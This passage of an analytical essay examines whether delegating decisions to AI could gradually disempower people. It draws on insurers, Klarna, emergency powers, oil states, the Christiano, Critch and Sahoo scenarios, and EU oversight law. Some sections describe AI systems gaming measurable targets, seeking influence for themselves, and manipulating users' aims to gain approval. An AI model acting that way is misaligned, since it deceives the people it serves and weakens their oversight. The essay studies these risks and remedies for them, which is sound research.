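Suppose the software's mistakes cost the insurer $2 million a year more than human handlers' would, and its managers look three years ahead. They should be willing to spend up to $6 million on going back to human handlers. If going back would cost $1 million in the first year and another $1 million for each year they wait, it stops being worthwhile after the sixth year. If they discover the mistakes in the eighth, they will keep software they would not choose if starting again. The supplier can also raise its price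 each year, as long as paying costs the insurer less than leaving.

An organization can also lose the people who understand its software. In April 2020, when the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The state's unemployment system was written in COBOL, which few working programmers had ever learned. New Jersey couldn't change the program quickly, and it couldn't process the claims by hand instead.

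Delegation also becomes harder to reverse when an organisation rebuilds its work around the software. Amazon's warehouse workers put many goods on whichever shelf has room, and the software records where each item is. This saves space and time, but without the software a worker could find a particular book only by searching the building. The insurer's first system drafted a letter and gave it to a handler. A later version might read the photographs, pay the customer and book the plumber in one operation, leaving no draft for a person to examine. To put a person back, the insurer would have to redesign the process so that she had something to decide.

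The volume of work can also grow to match what the machine can handle. A handler in the example used to decide fifteen claims a day and now signs sixty, so returning to the old method would take four times as many handlers for the same number of claims. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load had roughly doubled, so restoring the old level of attention would take about twice as many reviewers or half as many code changes.

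Even telling people to stop using AI may not work. In the first test run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25 per cent did so in the next run, despite stricter warnings. These programmers were online workers doing a one-off paid task. An employer has more control over its own staff, but they may have deadlines they can't meet without AI.

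### Organisations that changed course

Some firms have become less willing to delegate. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by VentureBeat, a technology publication. VentureBeat asked organisations with AI agents whether they let agents change live software without human review, or planned to within a year. The share that did or planned to fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

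The two samples are only roughly comparable, because VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. Of the 140 people in the August survey, 53 per cent had the final say over buying AI, compared with 44 per cent in July. This difference can't explain the fall, because people with the final say were keener on unreviewed changes in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among them alone, the share fell from 88 to 61 per cent. Other differences between the groups could still matter, and 19 points is a lot for company policy to shift in a month. Even with a random sample, the August figure would have a margin of error of about nine points.

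The surveys are also weak evidence about reversal, because the 75 and 56 per cent include firms that only planned to drop human review. In August, 32 per cent of organisations with agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, and 24 per cent were working towards it. A firm that abandons such a plan still has its reviewers, so it has nothing to rebuild. The results do suggest that managers respond to bad experiences. Of the organisations that test agents before release, 61 per cent said that in the past year an agent or other AI feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers.

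A few companies have taken back work they had handed over. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The workers' union objected that calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed and said the staff could keep their jobs. The decision was easy to reverse because the staff still knew the work and most had not left yet.

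In 2024 the payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began to recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. The company took back only part of the work, as the assistant still handled most enquiries. The reversal was also easier because new staff can learn customer service in weeks, and many people outside Klarna already knew how to do it.

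Aviation regulators have tried to restore manual flying, a skill that takes much longer to learn. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, reported that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand and encouraged airlines to give them more practice. Later that year it ordered airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from a stall, which happens when the wings lose lift. Because the order applied to every American airline, none could undercut the others by skipping the training. Pilots can also practise on an ordinary flight by switching off the autopilot in good weather, because the aircraft still has all its manual controls. It is less certain that airlines followed the FAA's advice on manual practice, since the US transport department's inspector general found in 2016 that the agency had no adequate way to check whether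 pilots were keeping up their manual skills.

### Emergency powers

Governments also delegate decisions under pressure, when a war or disaster leaves too little time for ordinary debate. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew like a ratchet, taking new powers in each crisis and giving up only some of them afterwards. Federal spending rose from $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, and was still nearly $3 billion in 1927. Higher prices, war debts and payments to veterans explain much of the increase since 1916, so spending is a crude measure of how much power the government kept. Higgs also argued that officials and businesses that benefit from a new programme defend it, courts treat it as a precedent, and the public gets used to it.

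Some emergency powers last long after the original crisis. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year since.

Other governments have handed powers back, even powers that had spread well beyond their original purpose. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the records. That December a driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost his case, but the judges criticised the police for routinely demanding cards in peacetime, and the government abolished the cards in February 1952. The agencies had found the records useful but could do their work without them. In 2022 Canada used its Emergencies Act to clear protest blockades and gave up the powers after nine days. Under the act, an emergency of this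 kind ends after 30 days unless the government extends it, and the government must hold an inquiry afterwards.

Emergency powers are in one respect easier to take back than decisions delegated to machines. A government usually declares an emergency on a particular day in a published document, so opponents know what they want to end. Nobody announces that an insurer has handed over so many small decisions that it can't work without its software. In another respect, machines may be easier to remove, since officials often want to keep their powers and software has no such ambition. But the managers who bought the software and the company that sells it may defend it for the same reasons that officials defend a programme.

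### When reversal works

Whether an organisation can take back a decision it has delegated seems to depend mainly on whether people who can do the work are still available and whether the process still lets them do it. The Australian bank had both. Klarna had lost some of its people but could replace them quickly. New Jersey had neither the people nor a process that could work without the old program. How long the machine has been making the decisions matters less in itself. Airliners have had autopilots for decades, but pilots can still take over because they still practise and the cockpit still has controls for them.

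Reversal also requires that someone with the power to order it would gain from it. Klarna's managers had a reason to reverse course because they were losing customers' goodwill. An insurer that profits from wrongly refused claims could leave the software in charge even if it had a full staff of experienced handlers. Competition can also remove the incentive if an insurer would be the only one returning to human decisions.

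The recent reversals by companies are weak evidence against the fifth premise, because they came early. The Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks and Klarna in little more than a year, while the hypothetical office took ten years without recruitment to go from 100 experienced handlers to 60. Most of the people whose work AI has taken over since 2023 are still of working age and remember how to do it.

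## Whether a whole society could lose control this way

Klarna could undo part of its delegation by recruiting people outside the company who still knew how to do the work, but a whole society has nobody outside it to recruit. Supporters of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis fear that humanity could lose control of its institutions step by step and then be unable to regain it.

### The argument about need

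Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also need people's work, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second reason because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people's work.

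Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers. Firms pay people to work and then compete for the money those people spend. If AI systems did most of the work, most of this money would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government whose police were machines that always obeyed would not have faced the risk that they would refuse to shoot protesters.

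Culture has depended on people because ideas could spread only through them. An idea that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can now produce and spread ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and those posts became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even an unrelated model, Llama 3.1 405B, takes on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it persists partly because machines reproduce it easily.

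Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions' incentives to drift away from what people want if AI removes the need for people. Suppose an economy produces $100 and people earn $60 of it. The economy then grows tenfold, but people's share falls to 10 per cent. They now have $100 instead of $60, but they no longer influence how the other $900 is spent. Kulveit and colleagues call this milder outcome relative disempowerment. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs. For example, if AI-run firms bid up the price of land, energy and food fivefold, $100 would buy only what $20 buys today.

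Because a society's economy, state and culture influence one another, damage to one can spread to the others, although a healthy state might correct a bad economy, or a healthy culture a bad state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Remedies can also create new problems. A government could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income, but it would then no longer need taxes from its citizens, who would rely on it for money.

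### Testing the comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world example is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. Before oil, Kuwait's rulers relied on taxes from merchants, who could demand a say in return. The political scientist Jill Crystal argued in 1990 that the merchants gave up much of this influence once oil made them rich and the rulers no longer depended on their taxes.

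The statistical evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and reported in 2011 that relying on oil had not made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and could keep the money.

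Norway found oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. Norway is only a partial test, because its government still taxes ordinary workers and needs them to run the country.

The Gulf states are a harder case for the argument that governments treat people well because they need them. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens have little say in government but receive generous public services. These economies need the foreign workers most, yet the workers have far fewer rights, and many have gone unpaid. Slave economies also depended on the people they abused. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold their work, and governments can have other reasons to treat people well, such as loyalty or shared identity.

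AI might weaken people's position more than oil has, because AI could replace soldiers and officials, which oil doesn't. But a ruler can seize an oil field and live on it for decades, whereas income from AI depends on chip suppliers, customers and software that others keep improving. Oil states therefore support the claim that people can be well off and have little influence, but they are much weaker evidence that governments stop providing for citizens they don't need.

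### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells a two-part story about AI. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. For example, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than safety. An AI system told to reduce reported crime might discourage victims from coming forward because that is easier than protecting them. Reported crime would then fall without people becoming any safer.

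*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a response on the forum LessWrong, points out that human institutions already chase figures, so the story depends on machine learning favouring measurable goals much more strongly than they do. Machine learning could also make institutions rely less on figures. For example, an AI system can read every letter of complaint a police force receives, which gives managers information that no crime statistic contains.

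In the second part of Christiano's story, training produces some AI systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Christiano thought people would more likely than not solve these problems well enough to avoid catastrophe.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagined companies adopting software that does their managers' jobs. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and eventually form a "production web" that doesn't need human workers. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but later can't stop the companies from using up land, water and air.

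Critch told the story in several versions. In one, managers lose their jobs first. In another, engineers do, and in a third, the banks automate to keep up. All the versions end the same way because competition pushes them in the same direction. He compared this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to hold back one member.

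Critics asked why a company would ever do this if its AI manager served its shareholders, who also need air. Critch answered that the manager would at first check its decisions with the board. The board would then find that these meetings slowed the company and tell the manager to hold fewer, even if the manager warned of the downsides. Every board might wish that all the others would stop.

Small departures from what the board wants could then add up. If each of 50 successive handovers preserved 99 per cent of the board's aims, only about 61 per cent would remain at the end. This assumes that the errors compound and that nobody corrects them. A board that noticed the errors after ten handovers could still step in.

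### From slow decisions to lost capacity

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies the idea to governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that when information systems promote whatever gets attention, officials face a stream of visible crises, and careful human discussion starts to look too slow. Officials delegate more decisions to AI systems, so people get less practice at making them. Experts who work on long-term problems leave or move to emergency work. Once enough have gone, people can no longer effectively challenge the systems' decisions, although they still vote and parliaments still pass budgets. The values built into the systems also stay fixed while people's values change.

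Sahoo ran a computer simulation in which human capacity falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. With standard safeguards, such as formal ways to contest decisions, the fall takes 25 to 35 years. Sahoo concludes that safeguards delay the outcome but don't prevent it. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not a forecast based on data about real governments.

A simpler invented model shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose a ministry has 100 experts, loses 5 per cent of them a year, and can't recover once it has fewer than 50. It reaches that point after 14 years. If a safeguard halves the rate of loss, it takes 28 years, which resembles Sahoo's result. But if the ministry keeps losing 5 per cent and recruits three new experts a year, the number settles at 60 and never falls to 50. Rebuilding capacity can therefore prevent a loss of control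 that would only be delayed by slowing the decline.

These accounts differ in whether they need misaligned AI, meaning systems whose aims differ from those of the people they work for.

| Account | What causes the loss of control | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions no longer depend on people | No. Each system can do what its owner asks |
| Christiano, part one | AI pursues measurable targets | Yes, because the targets differ from what people want |
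| Christiano, part two | AI systems seek influence for themselves | Yes |
| Critch | Automated companies compete | Critch thinks slight misalignment is enough, but his critics think the story needs more |
| Sahoo | Governments treat human judgement as a delay | No, although the systems promote attention over the public's interests |

### Loyal AI systems

If AI systems serve their users well, they could warn people that they are losing control and help them keep it. Few people have ever been able to afford a good lawyer, an economist and a lobbyist, and a loyal AI system might do the work of all three. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests.

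This is a strong objection, but it applies less well where people face a dilemma like that of the two insurers. A loyal adviser would correctly tell each insurer to drop human review, so the insurers need an agreement that binds them both. AI systems might make such agreements easier to negotiate and check, but they might also help firms find ways around them.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) go further in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, arguing that an AI system can reduce a person's agency even while it does what she intends, because it can influence her intentions. Simple, predictable aims are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so a system that seeks her approval can gain it more easily by making her aims simpler. She may not notice, because people can feel in control when they are not.

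In the simulations, this loss of control requires only that some options be more rewarding or easier to achieve than others, and that recommending an option make a person value it more. A system could drastically change a person's values even when its influence was between a tenth and a hundredth as strong as the person's other influences.

They propose that AI systems should protect agency as a separate goal. They define it roughly as

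*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₙ)

where each *g* is a goal open to the person and *f* measures how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Suppose she has three possible careers worth 5, 4 and 3, so her agency is 12. A plan that raises the first to 14 and rules out the others would raise her agency to 14, although it leaves her with one option. To prevent this, they multiply any goal that loses value by a penalty factor. But the factor multiplies whatever value the goal has left. A career that has disappeared is worth zero, and zero times any factor is still zero, so the plan still scores 14. The penalty would have to apply to the size of the loss instead.

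Arguably, a system that reshapes its user's aims isn't loyal to her, but developers would still have to look for this behaviour because her approval would not reveal it. The evidence from real assistants is limited. In the test described earlier, a preference model choosing among Claude's possible answers did not noticeably favour the disempowering ones. That is evidence against the idea that seeking approval always reduces agency, although the test covered only single answers and did not measure influence over years.

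### Owners and voters

People could also keep power by owning the machines. Many already own shares through their pensions, and if AI makes companies more profitable, those shares will pay more. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership isn't enough when technology changes quickly. England's landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. But a landowner who had sold some fields and bought railway shares could have gained from the new wealth, so the example mainly shows the danger of owning the wrong assets.

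Owners who spend some of their income also end up with a smaller share of wealth than those who reinvest everything, but this can take a long time. Suppose people own half of all wealth, companies that never pay anything out own the other half, and both earn 10 per cent a year. If people spend a tenth of their return, they will still own 39 per cent of all wealth after 50 years. If they spend half of it, they will own only 9 per cent, though they will be more than eleven times as rich as before. The larger dangers are that many people own almost nothing and that a government may stop protecting the property of people who own more.

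Voting doesn't depend on ownership. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that people can keep political influence after employers stop needing them. But pensioners live in societies that depend on their adult children's work, and no democracy has yet had an electorate in which hardly anyone's work was needed.

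Votes also matter only if somebody carries out the result. Today that takes thousands of officials, judges and police officers, many of whom would refuse to help a government that ignored an election. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could replace them while also making protests easier to predict and stop. Voters would then depend on whoever controlled those systems. So voters' power is safest if people keep these jobs, even if machines do most others.

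### Whether people had control to begin with

Some critics also object that institutions have never served people well, so humanity has no control to lose. Companies sold cigarettes for decades after scientists had shown that smoking kills, and states have started wars that most of their citizens didn't want.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. A group can have more or less control, and can have it over some things but not others. Humanity has had at least some, since governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is now recovering. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because AI may disrupt the processes people rely on. They think that AI far below superintelligence could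 cause such a loss, and that the potential for it has existed for a long time.

The objection still weakens the argument in one respect, because if institutions often fail people even while depending on them completely, dependence explains less of their good behaviour than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. AI could even improve institutions, for example by helping citizens find out what their government is doing. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" today. Their argument depends on AI making institutions worse, and evidence that institutions already fail people doesn't show that it will.

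### Temporary and permanent loss

People have often lost influence and regained it. South Korea, for example, was a dictatorship for much of the period from 1961 to 1987 and is now a democracy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions, even very important ones, doesn't meet this standard while people can still replace the system or change the institutions that use it.

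The paper breaks the path into steps and treats each as needing separate evidence. AI must take over important decisions, people must lose meaningful agency as a result, and they must have no way to regain it. Such a chain can be much less likely than any of its steps. If an outcome requires five steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole chain has about a 17 per cent chance. There may be several chains, though, so the total risk could be higher.

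Kulveit and colleagues could answer that past recoveries relied on governments needing people. Polish shipyard workers won concessions in 1980 because the government wanted ships and only they could build them. A strike by people whom machines could replace would achieve much less. We therefore can't judge from history how easily people would recover influence in a society that doesn't need them, but history doesn't support the claim that they never would.

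### What a panel of experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the harm that each of 24 risks from AI would cause by late 2030. The experts went through three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

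The list of risks came from a catalogue that Peter Slattery and colleagues compiled. One entry, loss of human agency and autonomy, covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, become unable to shape their own lives, or lose mental abilities. The entry is broader than gradual disempowerment because it includes harm to individuals in a society that remains under human control.

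The experts considered competition between developers and the concentration of power to be among the five most severe risks, but not loss of agency. In a scenario with practical safeguards, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was above 5 per cent for each of the 24 risks and above 10 per cent for only five. Loss of agency wasn't one of those five, so its average was between 5 and 10 per cent.

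These figures are less alarming than they sound, because "catastrophic" could mean a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina caused more damage than that in 2005. Other examples were much worse, such as a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy, and the experts may have had different examples in mind. If the 24 risks were independent, a 5 per cent chance of each would imply a 71 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, even with safeguards. The risks overlap, which lowers that chance, and the panel may also have overestimated small probabilities.

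The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. For dangerous AI capabilities, one of the two risks with the highest average severity, Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, with a margin from 16.9 to 26.4. The margin measures the precision of the panel's average, and individual experts may have been much further apart. Estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely. Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century, by any route, at about 3 per cent.

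Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies. A five-year period is also too short for this question. Even without safeguards, Sahoo's simulation takes at least 15 years to reach the point of no return, so an expert could consider gradual disempowerment very likely and still give it a low score for 2030.

### From organisations to societies

Some of the evidence about organisations applies directly to societies, because organisations make many of a society's decisions. If reviewers at insurers, hospitals and ministries all stop reading what they sign, people have less control over payments, treatment and benefits, whatever parliament does. Robodebt was already a failure of government, and it affected hundreds of thousands of people.

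The same cases show why we can't simply extend evidence about single institutions to a whole society. Neither the Australian government nor the Post Office corrected itself. Much of the correction came from courts, journalists and campaigners outside them, although it took years and came too late for some victims. A society could lose control only if these outside checks also failed at roughly the same time. That might happen if, for example, courts, newspapers and ministries all relied on the same few AI models, but no case described so far involved all of them failing together.

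Competition also eliminates slower states less quickly than slower firms, so a country may be able to keep human judges and officials longer than an insurer can keep human claims handlers.

The evidence is strongest for the early steps, in which people delegate decisions and check them less closely. The claim that AI will remove most of the need for human work is still a forecast. Researchers have found less hiring of young workers in some jobs exposed to AI, but no widespread displacement. Evidence from oil states partly supports the next claim, that governments listen less to people they don't need. The final step, in which failures in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce each other until people could not recover, has the least support. It rests on plausible arguments and simulations, and nobody has observed it in a modern society.

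## Rules that could keep delay and refusal affordable

A government can deal with insurers whose staff no longer read refusals even if it has not settled whether a whole society could lose control. Most remedies change what people gain or lose by waiting, checking or objecting. A remedy for the problem described in one premise may do nothing about the problem in another. For example, a rule that only gives a claims handler more time does little for her if she is afraid to object.

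### Friction at chosen points

Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic friction", which means making people stop and think at a few important steps. Software could have a reviewer decide before she sees the machine's answer, and could also let her choose whether to see it at all. It could prompt her to state what evidence would change her mind before she takes an action with serious consequences. Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries he will accept whatever it gives him.

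In a 2021 study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to add friction to the use of an AI system's suggestions. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on the AI system.

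Friction takes up reviewers' time, and a company that builds it into a product may lose users to a smoother product. Mitchell told CBS News, for *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, that the technology industry generally wants its systems to be frictionless. Friction also has to be rare, because a handler who had to answer the same question sixty times a day would soon click through it, as people do with other approval requests.

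### Review matched to the stakes

An organisation can spend longer checking some decisions if it stops checking others. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, urges them to match their controls to their risks and to how they use AI. In The Business Times, Pan suggests that banks consider the effect on the customer, the money at stake, how uncertain the decision is, and whether they could reverse it. He adds that the industry still needs evidence about where human checks catch serious problems.

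The claims office shows what a bank or insurer could gain. Suppose 12 of a handler's 60 daily claims are serious because they involve a refusal or a large sum. A mistake costs $46,000 in a serious claim and $1,000 in any other, so the average mistake still costs $10,000. The software gets 2 per cent of each kind wrong. A check of seven and a half minutes catches 20 per cent of the errors, and a half-hour check catches 60 per cent.

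| How the handler spends her day | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|
| Checks all 60 claims for 7.5 minutes each | $2,400 |
| Checks the 12 serious claims for 30 minutes each, and 12 of the others for 7.5 minutes each | $6,672 |

Both days take seven and a half hours, so the insurer prevents almost three times as much loss without hiring anyone. Customers with small claims are worse off, because the handler now prevents only $48 of their losses a day instead of $192.

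The plan fails if the insurer sorts the claims badly. If software does the sorting and puts a large claim in the wrong group, the decision on it may go out without a person reading it. An insurer might also count only its own losses and treat a wrong refusal as harmless, so a regulator would have to require insurers to include the customer's loss when they judge how serious a claim is.

### Rules that bind every rival

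An insurer that adopts longer checks on its own may lose business to one that doesn't. A rule that applies to every insurer removes that disadvantage, as a trading halt does by stopping every firm at once. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified health professional has to make that decision. Every insurer covered by the law bears the cost of this review and can pass some of it on to customers.

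The law doesn't cover Medicare Advantage plans, which federal law governs. A common rule can also fail when firms comply only on paper. The Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials in batches would have satisfied any rule that required only a doctor's signature.

Liability rules make a firm pay for its mistakes but let it decide how to prevent them. The insurer dropped its half-hour check when customers bore most of the loss from mistakes. It would have kept the check if it had had to cover the whole loss itself.

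Cash machines provide some evidence that this works. In 2006 the security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compared American and British banks. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund her or show that she was cheating. British banks could generally insist that their machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet they spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argued that British staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The two countries' banks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rules on disputes caused the difference.

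Courts can already hold firms responsible for what their software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares, although the airline denied responsibility for what the chatbot told him. He received about C$800, which few people would go to a tribunal to recover. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new rules that make software companies liable for defective products, but the rules cover injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses such as an unpaid claim.

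Liability also works poorly for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. And if courts punish mistakes but not delays, firms may check too much.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the EU's main rule against nominal review. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

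Article 14 doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that overseers must catch. An employer could show its staff a slide about automation bias, give them an override button, and leave the daily target unchanged. A regulator could still argue that nobody oversees sixty claims a day "effectively". The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

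These duties were to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the list includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It also includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not theft or water-damage claims, so Article 14 would not apply to the claims office. Nobody can yet measure whether Article 14 improves review.

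Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that rules requiring human oversight can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two problems. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice and overrule its good advice. The policies also make harmful systems look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official then takes the blame for the algorithm's mistakes.

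Green would require an agency to justify a system before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and reject it. Agencies would pay for the tests, and people would wait longer for systems that turned out to be useful.

Green's criticism is strongest where a rule requires only a human presence. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County caught some of their tool's errors, so human oversight sometimes works. But officials knew this only because researchers had studied the workers' decisions, and Green wants agencies to produce that kind of evidence beforehand.

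An employer could produce some of this evidence by planting known errors among the real cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training, and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that employers could use such records to judge staff, and that people may learn to improve the figures without reviewing any better. For example, a handler could make her reviews look longer by leaving each file open for ten minutes without reading it.

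### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

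A firm might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign the decision at the end. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

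The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, which matters because so few people appeal.

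The judgment might apply to the claims office if an outside company's software drafts refusals and handlers change only one in a hundred. So few changes would suggest that the insurer draws strongly on the drafts, although good drafts would also need few changes. But the case was about a score that one company passed to another, and the CJEU did not say how closely an employee must examine a recommendation. An Amsterdam appeal court considered a closer case in April 2023, about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

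The CJEU ruled on the subject again in February 2025. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh its interests against hers. PwC Legal advises that firms relying on credit scores should explain to customers how the scores affect decisions and provide "genuine human intervention".

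Lenders and credit agencies pay for these explanations and reviews, and may pass the cost on to borrowers. The person affected still has to ask for an explanation and understand it, and the employee who reconsiders her case may be as hurried as the one who signed the original decision.

Lawmakers may also weaken the rule. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the European Commission has proposed changes that would make Article 22 more permissive than the current prohibition with limited exceptions. The governments' draft compromise appears to drop these changes, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

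Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 protects a handler whose employer punishes her for overruling the software. The EU's Platform Work Directive does protect staff who oversee automated decisions at companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. It forbids employers to dismiss or discipline them for doing their job, which includes overriding the system. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Even with such protection, an insurer could discourage its handlers from overruling the software by setting a target that leaves no time to object.

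### Keeping the ability to take decisions back

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. On the insurer's five-member committee, a rule could reserve three seats for people, giving them a majority over the two AI systems. A weaker rule might allow four AI members but require the one human's approval for every decision. She could then block any decision but would need AI votes to pass one.

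The insurer would have to pay three people instead of one. The rule would also achieve little if all three signed whatever the software recommended. Boudreaux told RAND that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Nobody has yet tested the proposed thresholds.

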